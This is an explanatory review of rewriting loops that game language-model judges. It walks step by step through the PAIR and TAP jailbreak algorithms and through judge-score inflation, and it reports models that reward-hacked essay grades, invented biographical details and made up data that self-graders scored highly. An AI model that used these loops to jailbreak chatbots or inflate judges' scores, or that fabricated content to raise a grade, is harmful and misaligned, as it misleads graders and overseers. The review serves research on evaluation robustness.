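# Rewriting loops that raise a language-model judge's score

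## How a rewriting loop works

In a rewriting loop, one language model repeatedly revises a text while a second, the judge, grades each version, and the grades guide the next revision. Researchers call the rewriting model the attacker model, a term from computer security. The term doesn't imply bad intent here, since the same procedure can help a student polish an essay or a company raise its chatbot's rank on a leaderboard.

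Judges matter because people act on their scores. Developers use the scores to rank chatbots and to train new ones. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) note in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that the AI conference AAAI has tried out machine-written reviews in its official process. Anyone whose text goes before a judge has a reason to find out what raises the score, and a rewriting loop automates that search. Researchers who study these loops ask how many calls to the judge a large gain takes, and whether the gain comes from better texts and arguments or from weaknesses of the judge.

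### The judge

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. The operator supplies the text and instructions, often a rubric, and the model writes an assessment that ends with a verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one text an absolute score, such as a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two texts. In reference-guided scoring, it also receives a reference answer, which helps with factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

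Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, define a judge as a function from an evaluation context to a probability distribution over a set of labels. For pointwise scoring, the context is a question and an answer, and the labels might be 1 to 5. For pairwise comparison, the context is a question and two answers, and the labels are win, tie and lose. Under this definition, a text has a probability of receiving each possible score rather than a single score, and each call to the judge draws one score from that distribution.

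The judging format affects how much information a loop gets from each call. Pointwise scores were coarse in the experiments of *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), where the judge used only about 20 distinct values and gave two responses identical scores 67% of the time. Direct comparison almost always produced a winner, but a win can be weak evidence that one answer is better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers fifty times each. The models often named a winner even though the average scores they gave the two answers were close. The mean gap was only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other.

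A higher score may not change any decision. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests these outcomes separately. An attack succeeds in its pointwise tests if it raises the score of a deliberately poor answer, but in its pairwise tests only if the judge picks the poor answer over a good one.

### Why the same text gets different scores

Language models write by sampling. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likely options. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that the output of commercial model services still varies at temperature 0, even though this setting should make it repeatable.

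Yagubyan found that at the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of repeated comparisons went against the judge's majority verdict, and for more than a quarter of the questions the rate was above 20%. Temperature 0 cut the average to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. A single score on the ten-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Rephrasing the grading prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. He chose answers close in quality, so verdicts should be steadier for texts that differ more in quality.

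Judges differ a lot in how much their scores vary when they rate the same paper repeatedly. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, ran four openly available models three times on each of 984 scientific papers, and for 40.5% of papers at least one run gave a different score from the others. The three reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* had a typical spread (standard deviation) of only 0.10 to 0.28 points on a ten-point scale, perhaps partly because two of them ran at a temperature of 0.1. A noise estimate from one judge therefore can't be applied to another.

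A judge can still be wrong with sampling switched off, and it will tend to make the same error each time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) compared judging with and without sampling, using three judges that checked summaries for factual consistency. Each judge agreed with human labels slightly less often without sampling than when it took the majority of three sampled runs. The best judge agreed 79.2% of the time without sampling and 80.6% with the majority vote.

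The usual remedy is to ask the judge for several scores and average them. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average of four independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, but it takes four calls instead of one.

### The loop in steps

Most loops are variations on the procedure below. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar one on the abstracts of scientific papers.

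1. The judge scores the original text, preferably several times. The average is the baseline.
2. The attacker model writes one or more candidates, that is, rewritten versions of the current text.
3. The judge scores each candidate, and the loop averages the scores.
4. The loop selects. The best candidate replaces the current text if its average is higher; if not, the current text stays.
5. The loop goes back to step 2, or stops because it has reached a set number of rounds, a target score or the end of its budget.

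One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a round. One call to the judge is a query. The cost in queries follows directly:

queries = rounds × candidates per round × scores per candidate

Scoring the original adds a few more queries, and calls to the attacker model are extra. The number of rounds alone doesn't determine how many queries a loop makes. Li and colleagues ran 5 rounds with 4 candidates per round and 6 scores per candidate in most of their experiments on abstracts, which makes 120 queries. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, also rewrote abstracts, but used 32 rounds, 8 candidates and 8 scores, which makes 2,048 queries. The loop in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* runs for at most 8 rounds, with one revised paper and 3 reviews in each, so it makes at most 24 queries, but each revision can change most of the paper.

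In an invented example, a landlord is keeping a former tenant's whole deposit because of a stain on the bedroom carpet and some marks on the hallway wall. The tenant writes to a dispute service: "The stain was there before I moved in. I did leave some marks in the hallway." The file also includes photographs and a move-in report. The service uses a language-model judge to rate, from 1 to 10, how well a statement supports returning the deposit. The tenant's rewriting loop runs for three rounds, with two candidates per round and four scores per candidate.

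| Round | Version | Scores | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Original statement | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 | Baseline |
| 1 | Points to the move-in report, which the landlord signed and which records the stain | 6, 5, 6, 5 | 5.5 | Kept |
| 1 | Takes a more polite tone | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 4.5 | Dropped |
| 2 | Adds numbered headings and stock legal phrases | 6, 7, 6, 7 | 6.5 | Kept |
| 2 | Halves the length | 5, 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | Dropped |
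| 3 | Calls the hallway marks "ordinary wear after three years" | 7, 8, 7, 6 | 7.0 | Kept |
| 3 | Adds an apology for the marks | 6, 6, 5, 7 | 6.0 | Dropped |

The loop has used 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 queries, plus 4 for the baseline. The score gain, the final score minus the original one, is 2.5 points. This gain is calculated from selection scores, the scores used to pick the winners, so part of it may be due to lucky draws. Fresh scores, drawn after the choice is final, give a safer figure. If four fresh scores for the last version were 7, 6, 6 and 7, the gain would fall to 2.0 points.

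### How loops differ

The designer of a loop first has to decide what the attacker model may change. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, let it rewrite whole college-application essays. Kaneko allowed changes to the abstract only, and rejected any candidate whose measured meaning strayed too far from the original or that scored much worse on a statistical test of naturalness. Yang and colleagues, in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, divided each paper into a free zone (abstract, introduction, related work, discussion, conclusion), a limited zone (methods and analysis, where the model could rephrase but not alter facts) and a fixed zone (data, tables, figures, equations, proofs). Rules like these aim at content-fixed edits, which change wording, framing or layout but leave evidence, results and claims as they were. At the other extreme, Hatzel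 and colleagues included a setting in which the editing model was free to fabricate results. Gains under stricter rules are better evidence of the judge's sensitivity to presentation. None of these loops depends on prompt injection, which is text inside a submission that gives the judge instructions.

Loops also differ in what the judge returns. A win or a loss against a rival text gives the attacker model the least information. A score shows how well a version did but not why, so the model has to guess from examples. Kaneko showed the model the previous round's paraphrases with their scores and asked for a new one likely to score higher. Written comments give far more information per query. If the judge in the deposit case had commented that the claim about the stain lacked support, the attacker model could have gone straight to the move-in report.

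Loops also differ in which versions they keep. In the essay loop of Pan and colleagues, each revision replaces the last one whatever its score, so a bad edit stays until a later one repairs it. Keeping only the best version so far, as in the deposit case, avoids this, but the loop can get stuck on a version that no small edit improves. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang and colleagues keep a pool of the highest-scoring answers and pick one at random to edit next, so the loop can continue several lines of revision.

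Finally, the attacker may not have access to the judge that counts. Hatzel and colleagues write one step of the loop as

sⁱ⁺¹ = μ(sⁱ, f(M′, ρ′, sⁱ))

Here sⁱ is the current version of the paper, f(M′, ρ′, sⁱ) is the review that model M′ produces under prompt ρ′, and μ is the editor, which turns the paper and review into the next version. The primes mark the author's own model and prompt, which may differ from the conference's. An author who cannot query the conference's reviewer has to optimize against this substitute and hope for transfer, meaning that a text tuned to one judge or judging prompt also gains with another. In the study's experiments, the substitute and the conference's reviewer were identical, which is the easy case for the author.

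These differences make headline results hard to compare, and so does the attack success rate, the share of texts for which a loop counts as successful. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* a paper counts if its average score rises by at least one point out of ten. Li and colleagues, in their main measure for abstracts, require a statistically significant rise across eight reviews. For *Turning Bias into Bugs* any increase will do. That last threshold is generous when the judge is noisy: Hatzel and colleagues had unedited papers reviewed repeatedly, and 27% of them ended with a higher score than they started with. (28% ended lower.)

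### True quality and measured score

A rewriting loop raises the judge's score, but checking whether the text has also improved requires a standard other than the judge. Pan and colleagues use ratings from humans who follow the same rubric as the judge, and treat the judge as an imperfect substitute for those ratings. They call it reward hacking when the judge's ratings rise while the human ratings stay flat or fall. Li and colleagues express the same idea in symbols. Let f be the AI reviewer's score and V the verdict of a consensus of responsible experts. The attacker tries to rewrite a text x into a text x′ so that f(x′) is much greater than f(x) while V(x′) is roughly equal to V(x), where "roughly" allows for the noise in human reviewing.

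Concern about gaming scores predates language models. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes gaming as the use of methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", bring an unintended advantage. It connects gaming to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) uses cause and effect to distinguish improvement, which changes what the score is meant to predict, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. For a loan applicant, paying off debts is improvement because it makes them a safer borrower, and merely learning which boxes to tick on the form is gaming.

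The line is slightly different for texts, because a rewrite can improve the case a text makes but can't change the facts, such as what happened to the tenant's carpet. Counting every edit to the tenant's statement as gaming for that reason seems wrong, since an edit might point to decisive evidence. A natural test is whether a careful, competent evaluator with the same file would also rate the new version higher. A score gain is persuasion if this evaluator would share it because the text gives better reasons or shows its merits more clearly, and a judge exploit if the evaluator would not share it because it rests on a quirk or blind spot of the judge.

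In the deposit case, the gain in round 1 comes from persuasion. The signed report was already in the file and bears directly on the dispute, and a human adjudicator who had overlooked it would want it pointed out. The gain in round 2 is a judge exploit, at least if the statement was already easy to follow, because headings and legal phrases add no reason to return the money.

Round 3 is harder to assess. Rental rules commonly distinguish damage from ordinary wear, so the new wording may supply a consideration that the tenant had failed to raise. It may also give the judge a conclusion to copy. The adjudicator has to decide whether the marks are ordinary wear, and calling them that proves nothing. Someone who looked at the photographs would also score the new version higher if they saw light scuffs, but not if they saw gouges. The edit may not even be content-fixed, since "I left some marks"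 and "the marks are ordinary wear" are arguably different claims.

The classification also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a loop makes a scientific paper easier to follow without changing its results. A careful reviewer would raise the presentation score but not the soundness score. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, by Yang and colleagues, likewise holds that reviewers may credit clearer writing, but that presentation should not systematically inflate a paper's perceived scientific value. The same edit can therefore be persuasion when it raises the presentation score and a judge exploit when it raises the soundness score.

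## Automated red-teaming: the PAIR and TAP algorithms

The rewriting loop took its present form in security testing. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and red teams test that training by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply anyway. Early red teams either wrote jailbreaks by hand, which was slow, or had a program search for character strings that worked. The best-known program, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needed the chatbot's internal weights and about 256,000 queries per run, and its strings made little sense to a human reader. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used a language model to do the search instead. Their algorithm, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), only needs to send prompts and read the answers, which any customer can do.

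### PAIR

PAIR uses three models. The attacker writes prompts, the target is the chatbot under test, and the judge scores the target's answers. The objective, which is the harmful request the attacker tries to get the target to answer, stays the same throughout.

1. The attacker model reads the conversation so far, writes a short comment on what to improve, and then writes a new prompt.
2. The target answers the prompt.
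3. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means full and detailed compliance.
4. If the score is 10, the loop stops and returns the prompt. If not, the prompt, answer and score join the conversation, and the loop goes back to step 1.

The attacker model therefore works from a full record of its earlier attempts, while the target receives only the newest prompt. Including the written comment from step 1 raised PAIR's success rate against Google's PaLM-2 from 56% of objectives to 72%. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the rate was 58%, compared with 72% for the less capable Vicuna-13B, perhaps because Vicuna has fewer safeguards.

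PAIR runs N of these conversations, called streams, in parallel, each for at most K rounds, so it sends the target at most N × K prompts. Adding streams gives more variety, and adding rounds gives more refinement. Chao and colleagues chose 20 streams of 3 rounds, a cap of 60 prompts. They had tried up to 8 rounds against GPT-3.5 and found that jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round, with diminishing returns after that. Beyond 50 rounds the results got worse, possibly because the attacker model was repeating itself. PAIR in its standard setting is thus closer to twenty short attempts than to one long revision, and a first-round success doesn't depend on feedback at all because the attacker model hasn't received any yet.

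### TAP

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) identified two kinds of waste in PAIR. All the streams start from the same instructions, so many of their first prompts follow nearly the same strategy. Most of the prompts also drift off topic, meaning they no longer ask for what the objective describes. The paper's algorithm, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), adds branching to reduce the repetition and pruning to remove off-topic prompts.

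In each round of TAP, the attacker model writes four variations of every prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards variations that no longer request the same thing as the objective. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10. The search ends if any answer scores 10. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, each with its own history. With at most ten rounds, TAP generates at most 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 prompts. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

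Mehrotra and colleagues removed each addition in turn, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of objectives and sent the target an average of 22.5 prompts. Without the off-topic check, it sent an average of 55.4 prompts and succeeded on 72%. With a single variation per prompt, it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers repeated that version 40 times to make up for its smaller budget.

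"Tree of Attacks" suggests that sending more prompts led to fewer successes because TAP keeps only ten prompts per round, so a large batch of off-topic prompts can push out all the on-topic ones. Leaving the off-topic prompts in the history as a warning didn't work, because they made the next prompt more likely to be off topic too.

Jailbreaks transferred unevenly between targets. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on GPT-4, 60% also worked on Vicuna, but only 6% of those that worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4. TAP's prompts showed the same pattern.

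### What "twenty queries" counts

In these papers, a query is a call to the target, not to the judge. The table gives success rates and mean query counts for the original test of PAIR, a rerun of PAIR by Mehrotra's team, and TAP. In all three, GPT-4 judged attempts at the same 50 objectives, and a score of 10 counted as success.

| Target | PAIR, original test | PAIR, rerun | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
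| Vicuna-13B | 100%, 11.9 queries | 94%, 14.7 queries | 98%, 11.8 queries |
| GPT-3.5 | 60%, 15.6 | 56%, 37.7 | 76%, 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 62%, 16.6 | 60%, 39.6 | 90%, 28.8 |
| PaLM-2 | 72%, 14.6 | 86%, 27.6 | 98%, 16.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 10%, 33.8 | 0%, 60.0 | 4%, 66.4 |

The original test averaged queries only over the objectives on which PAIR succeeded, whereas the rerun and the TAP figures include failures. This probably explains most of the gap between the two PAIR columns. On GPT-4, for instance, PAIR failed on 38% of objectives. If each failure used the full 60 queries, the average over all objectives would have been about 33 instead of 16.6. Twenty queries is therefore roughly the average for a successful attack, and the expected number for a new objective is higher because the attack may fail.

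The query count also leaves out calls to the other models. Each PAIR query also takes one call to the attacker model and one to the judge, so 16.6 queries mean about 50 calls. The count omits more for TAP, because a variation that fails the off-topic check has used a call to the attacker and one to the evaluator but adds no query. Part of TAP's saving therefore comes from shifting work from the target to the helper models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a success rate that falls with the number of steps used. PAIR's score drops more than GCG's on this measure, probably because each PAIR iteration takes more compute.

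Some successes may also come from the number of attempts alone. If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, with no improvement in the attack. Over PAIR's maximum of 60 attempts, it would become 45%. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, without any rewriting. Their language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, compared with none when each request was sent once. PAIR, with nine attempts per request, reached 8% on the same model. The numbers of attempts are too unequal for a fair comparison, but the results show that a loop needs to be compared with plain repetition before anyone attributes its successes to feedback.

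### Later findings on rounds and judges

PAIR is no longer a leading method. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) uses it because it is neither the weakest available attack nor one of the strongest. Both algorithms still sometimes succeed on recent models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran TAP with 7,826 harmful requests and confirmed jailbreaks for 8.5% of them on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. PAIR reached 7.7% on Opus 4.8 with a smaller set of requests. These rates are far below those in the table for every target except Llama 2, but they aren't directly comparable because Franco used different requests and a much smaller TAP tree, and counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judges agreed.

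Most later evidence supports the claim by PAIR's designers that successes come early. Franco found that they usually came within one or two refinement steps. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) recorded scores over conversations of up to ten rounds with three frontier models. Three of the four jailbreaks came in round 1 and the other in round 2, and average scores were flat or falling afterwards. The study covered only 15 conversations, however, and its setup differed from PAIR's in two ways that may have held later scores down. The attacker model never received the scores, and the target could read the whole conversation.

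*SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026) is a counterexample, and its task is closer to judging. It ran a PAIR loop against models that rank options using text from the web. The share of trials that reached first place rose from 9.7% after one round to 32.3% after five and 50.0% after twenty. Some of the attacks were prompt injections, so the result doesn't show what honest rewording could achieve. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

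A loop's measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran PAIR against three target models and scored the answers with three tests. Its success rate was 88–96% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, 34–60% according to a trained classifier, and 8–34% according to a language-model judge with a rubric. The five judges in Franco's panel rated the same answers, and the share they labeled harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also found only moderate correlation between judges' verdicts on individual answers.

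Judges seem to agree more when ranking models than when ranking attack methods. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) ranked 79 models by how often jailbreaks succeeded against them, once with a keyword test and once with a language-model judge. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be identical order. But one of the eight attack methods that Nguyen's team tested came first under keyword matching and last under the language-model judge.

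A loop can make a judge's errors worse because it stops as soon as the judge marks an answer as a success. Franco gave PAIR up to 96 attempts per request and used a fast scorer to determine when to stop. The panel later confirmed only 15.5% of the successes this scorer had marked for PAIR on Opus 4.8, compared with 54.4% for TAP. Each extra attempt gives a lenient scorer another chance to end the search on a harmless answer.

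### Prompt optimization from scored history

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop, called Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), to find instructions that help a model do a task well. At each step, an optimizer model reads a few sample problems and the 20 best instructions so far, listed with their scores in ascending order. It then writes eight new instructions meant to score higher. A second model tries each one on a fixed sample of problems, and the percentage of correct answers is the instruction's score. A run lasts 200 steps by default.

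On school mathematics problems, one run started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5%. By step 6 it had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. Its best instruction, found at step 107, scored 80.2%. To check whether the history mattered, the researchers had the optimizer write 50 instructions in a single step, without feedback. None beat the starting instruction, whereas the loop had reached 78.2% after roughly the same number of candidates. Results were also worse when the history listed the earlier instructions without their scores. This is better evidence for the value of feedback than PAIR's success rates. The benefit may depend on a capable optimizer, since *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reports limitations when small models are used as optimizers.

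OPRO also shows how sensitive a score can be to wording. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% on new problems, while "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored 49.4%. The loop also overfitted, partly tuning its instructions to the sample problems, so scores on those were often 5% to 20% higher than on new ones. Testing on new problems with known answers shows how much of a gain is real, but a judge's opinion of an essay can't be checked against an answer key.

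Kaneko's loop for paper abstracts borrows from this design. PAIR's history also contains scores, but it lists the attempts in chronological order and includes the target's answers.

### When the judge becomes the target

In PAIR and TAP, the judge only measures whether the target model has complied with the attacker's request. When the judge itself is the target, it scores the attacker model's text directly. In red-teaming, an answer that only the loop's own judge rates as harmful is a false alarm, and Franco's panel discarded such answers. But a student who wants a higher grade benefits when this judge overrates an essay, even if no other judge would.

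The score is also more informative when the loop rewrites essays than when it searches for jailbreaks. Jailbreak tests usually reduce the score to yes or no, and refusals cluster at the bottom of the scale. In Owiredu-Ashley's conversations, most scores were 1 or 2 out of 5, which gives an attacker model with access to them little information. An ordinary essay starts somewhere in the middle of the scale, and a rise from 5.2 to 5.6 can show which edit helped if it exceeds the judge's noise. Long conversations might therefore help more against a judge than they did for PAIR.

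Unlike a jailbreak, which either works or doesn't, a rewriting loop has no natural stopping point, since an essay that has risen from 5 to 7 might still reach 8. "Queries per success" therefore means little until someone defines success. The score gain after a given number of queries is easier to interpret.

Finally, the rewrite may have to preserve the original meaning. A rewritten abstract has to report the same study, whereas a jailbreak prompt is disposable because only the answer counts, and TAP's off-topic check requires only that the prompt still make the same request. Even in red-teaming, optimization can erode the original meaning. *CHASE* (2026) trained an attacker model over three cycles against an increasingly tough defender, and raw success rose while fidelity to the original requests fell. PAIR has the same weakness when researchers apply it to abstracts. A loop aimed at a judge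 therefore needs a stricter version of TAP's check, and running it before scoring avoids using judge queries on rejected versions.

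## Essays edited and graded by the same model

In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, a language model edited college-application essays and the same model graded them. Both prompts asked only for better essays according to a rubric, whereas an attacker model in red-teaming is instructed to get past a defense. With the weaker of the two models in the study, the grades still rose well above those of human readers, who thought the essays got worse in the last round.

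### The experiment

The researchers started with 23 personal essays from a public collection compiled in 2019, so language models are unlikely to have helped write them. Each essay went through five rounds in which the judge wrote comments and scores, and the attacker model (the paper calls it the author) used them to write the next version. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other. Neither role's prompt identified the other party as a language model.

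The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on four rubric items: conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth of reflection, vividness of detail, and style. It also gave an overall score. To calibrate the judge, the researchers showed it a good and a poor sample essay with their scores.

The prompts also contained drafts, comments and scores from earlier rounds. The judge and the attacker model each saw either one or three of these rounds, which made four settings. Each setting used 23 essays, so every model produced 92 series of drafts.

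Two other sets of graders scored the same essays. The first was 23 people hired online, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. Three of them graded each essay with the same rubric, and nobody read two versions from the same series. The second was a copy of the judge that saw each essay alone and whose comments never reached the attacker model. The paper calls this copy the offline judge and the one in the loop the online judge.

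### Inside and outside the loop

With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the human scores and stayed high, even when the human scores fell in the last round. Scores from the judge outside the loop stayed close to the human scores.

Both judges were GPT-3.5 reading the same essays, but only one could see the conversation. The extra points therefore came from the conversation, not the essay, and a student who submitted the final version to a fresh copy of the model would not have received them. Randomly high scores can't explain the gap, because this loop doesn't select by score.

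Pan and colleagues call the effect in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking usually arises in training, when an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to raise a flawed score. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), for instance, training raised a judge's pass rate in three of five runs while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the essay loop, the weights never change and all the optimization happens in the text of the prompts.

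GPT-4 showed a milder effect. Its scores were still higher than the human scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. The researchers suggest that stronger models may be less susceptible, although a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

### Why grammar improved and depth did not

For GPT-3.5, conventions was the only rubric item on which both the judge's and the humans' scores rose steadily. On the other three, the human scores leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. Pan and colleagues think the attacker and the judge make the same mistakes about quality because they are the same model and rely on the same shortcuts. There is little room for such mistakes in grammar, which has fairly clear rules, but a model can easily mistake ornate writing for depth or style, which lack such rules.

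In one of the published GPT-4 series, for example, the original was a plain essay on happiness. The rubric's top band for detail mentions metaphoric language, and the first revision called happiness an "elusive butterfly". The judge's feedback included praise for the butterfly in every later round. By the fifth revision, the essay also used a waltz, a velvet cocoon and a symphony as metaphors. The judge's scores had risen from mostly 6s to all 10s after three revisions.

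The essay judge scored everything in one call, so those 10s aren't independent measurements. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of machine essay grading, found that sub-scores from a single call reflect a common impression, and that scoring each item in a separate call halved this effect.

A more serious problem in the same series is that GPT-4 invented details about the writer's life. When the judge asked for personal examples, GPT-4 added a lonely semester during the writer's "college years", although the essay was for a college application. When the judge asked for more, GPT-4 added a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. Neither detail appears in the original essay. The judge rewarded both additions, and a human reader who saw only the revised essay could not know that they were made up. The human scores therefore measure how good an essay seems under the rubric, which has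 no item for truth. An admissions officer who knew the facts would be unlikely to agree that the essay had improved.

Another 2024 study of feedback loops, by Alexander Pan, Erik Jones and colleagues, examines this kind of side effect. According to the essay paper, a model repeatedly revised tweets to make them more engaging, and they also became more toxic. The study used simulated readers. In such a case, the score can accurately measure its target while the loop damages a quality that the score doesn't measure.

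### The role of shared history

The gap between the judge in the loop and the human readers depended on how much each role could see. For GPT-3.5 the pattern was:

| | Attacker model sees 1 earlier round | Attacker model sees 3 earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge sees 1 earlier round** | Clear gap | No significant gap |
| **Judge sees 3 earlier rounds** | No significant gap | Largest gap |

Pan and colleagues conclude that whether the editor and grader share a history matters more than how long that history is. They suspect that as the shared conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish the two roles make up a smaller share of the prompt, and the model increasingly misreads the rubric in the same way in both roles.

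Two simpler explanations don't fit all the results. If the only problem were how the model reads the rubric, the judge outside the loop should have inflated its scores too. If seeing earlier drafts were enough to cause inflation, a judge that saw three earlier rounds should have inflated its scores no matter what the attacker model saw.

But the pattern may not be reliable. Each cell of the table is based on the same 23 essays, and a real gap could fail to reach statistical significance in a sample that small. To show that shared history makes the difference, the researchers would have to compare the settings directly.

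The scores were also noisy. In a published GPT-3.5 series, the attacker model once returned its previous essay unchanged, despite an instruction not to copy. The judge repeated its earlier praise word for word but lowered the scores for detail from 9 to 7 and for depth from 9 to 8.

Essay quality is also partly a matter of taste. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) reviewed studies published from 2022 to August 2025 and found that agreement varied substantially from study to study. A gap between a judge's scores and those of a few dozen readers is therefore fairly weak evidence that the judge is wrong. Comparing the judge inside the loop with the one outside it helps, because both are models and a difference in taste between people and models can't explain their disagreement.

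### A fresh judge as the first control

Any later study of a rewriting loop needs at least a judge that hasn't seen the editing conversation. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the score rose because of the new text or because of the conversation around it. To run this control, a researcher opens a new conversation for each call, shows the judge either the original or the final text, and compares the average scores. With four scores for each version, this takes only eight queries.

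Telling the judge to ignore a text's revision history is not a substitute for withholding it. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. In tests on one model and task, neither a warning to disregard the note nor a request to reason step by step reduced the effect.

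This pull was downward, whereas the essay judge's scores rose. An anchor could still have affected the essay loop. It would have slowed the first rise in the judge's scores, but could then have kept them high while the human scores fell.

Expectation may also help explain the higher scores. The essay judge's prompt said that the writer would improve the essay according to its feedback, so a judge that saw the earlier drafts had reason to expect progress. *MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system that writes market research reports, addressed the same concern about its reviewer model by having a model compare versions with their order hidden. The model still consistently preferred the later versions. Expectation can't have produced that result, although a preference for model-written prose might have.

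Scores can also inflate when a model sees only the latest version of its text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested six models this way for up to ten rounds on translation and other tasks. Each model kept a revision only if it scored the revision higher than the previous version. On translations from Yoruba, scored from −25 to 0, GPT-4 overrated its first attempts by 8.1 points relative to a human rater, and its tenth-round versions by 14.6. The rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. Part of this growth may come from keeping revisions that scored high by chance. Scoring the kept versions again would remove that part, but not the effect of flaws the model misses every time.

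A fresh model judge can't establish on its own whether the editing improved the essays. In a blind comparison of stories, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model judge favored AI-written stories and differed from human raters on all 11 dimensions of creativity. A judge from a different developer is a useful second check, but only score gains can be compared between the two judges, because raw scores can differ widely. *LLM Judges as Raters* found two models that agreed equally well with human graders but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

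### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are long out of date, and no one seems to have repeated the essay experiment with current models and human readers. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) is the closest counterpart. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, wrote small research projects and revised them twice. Each model also graded its own projects and the other models'. The graders never saw earlier drafts.

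The average score rose from 59% to 76%. When the six models other than the writer graded the same work, it rose from 58% to 73%, so most of the gain remained with different judges. But writers who revised twice without feedback also improved, to 65%. Nearly half the gain therefore came from further revision alone. Pan and colleagues made no such comparison, so their study can't show how much the judge's comments contributed to the changes in the essays.

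Models still tended to overrate their own work, by about 9 percentage points on average. The gap was 37 points for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol scored their own work slightly lower than the other graders did. These figures partly reflect how strictly each model grades in general, but they fit the suggestion that stronger models are less prone to overrating their own work.

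Haiku is also the clearest example of a blind spot shared by writer and judge. In 15 of its 21 first submissions, it made up data and presented them as real, for which the rules required a zero. Haiku gave its first submissions an average of 54%, while Opus 5.5 gave them 2%. Alexander then planted made-up data in a good project by another model. Six graders gave it zero, but Haiku gave it 100%. Nearly all the graders missed subtler faults, such as a wrong headline result, which lowered the average score only from 95% to 92%. No human graded the revised projects, so nobody knows how much of the overall gain would appear in a careful reader's grades.

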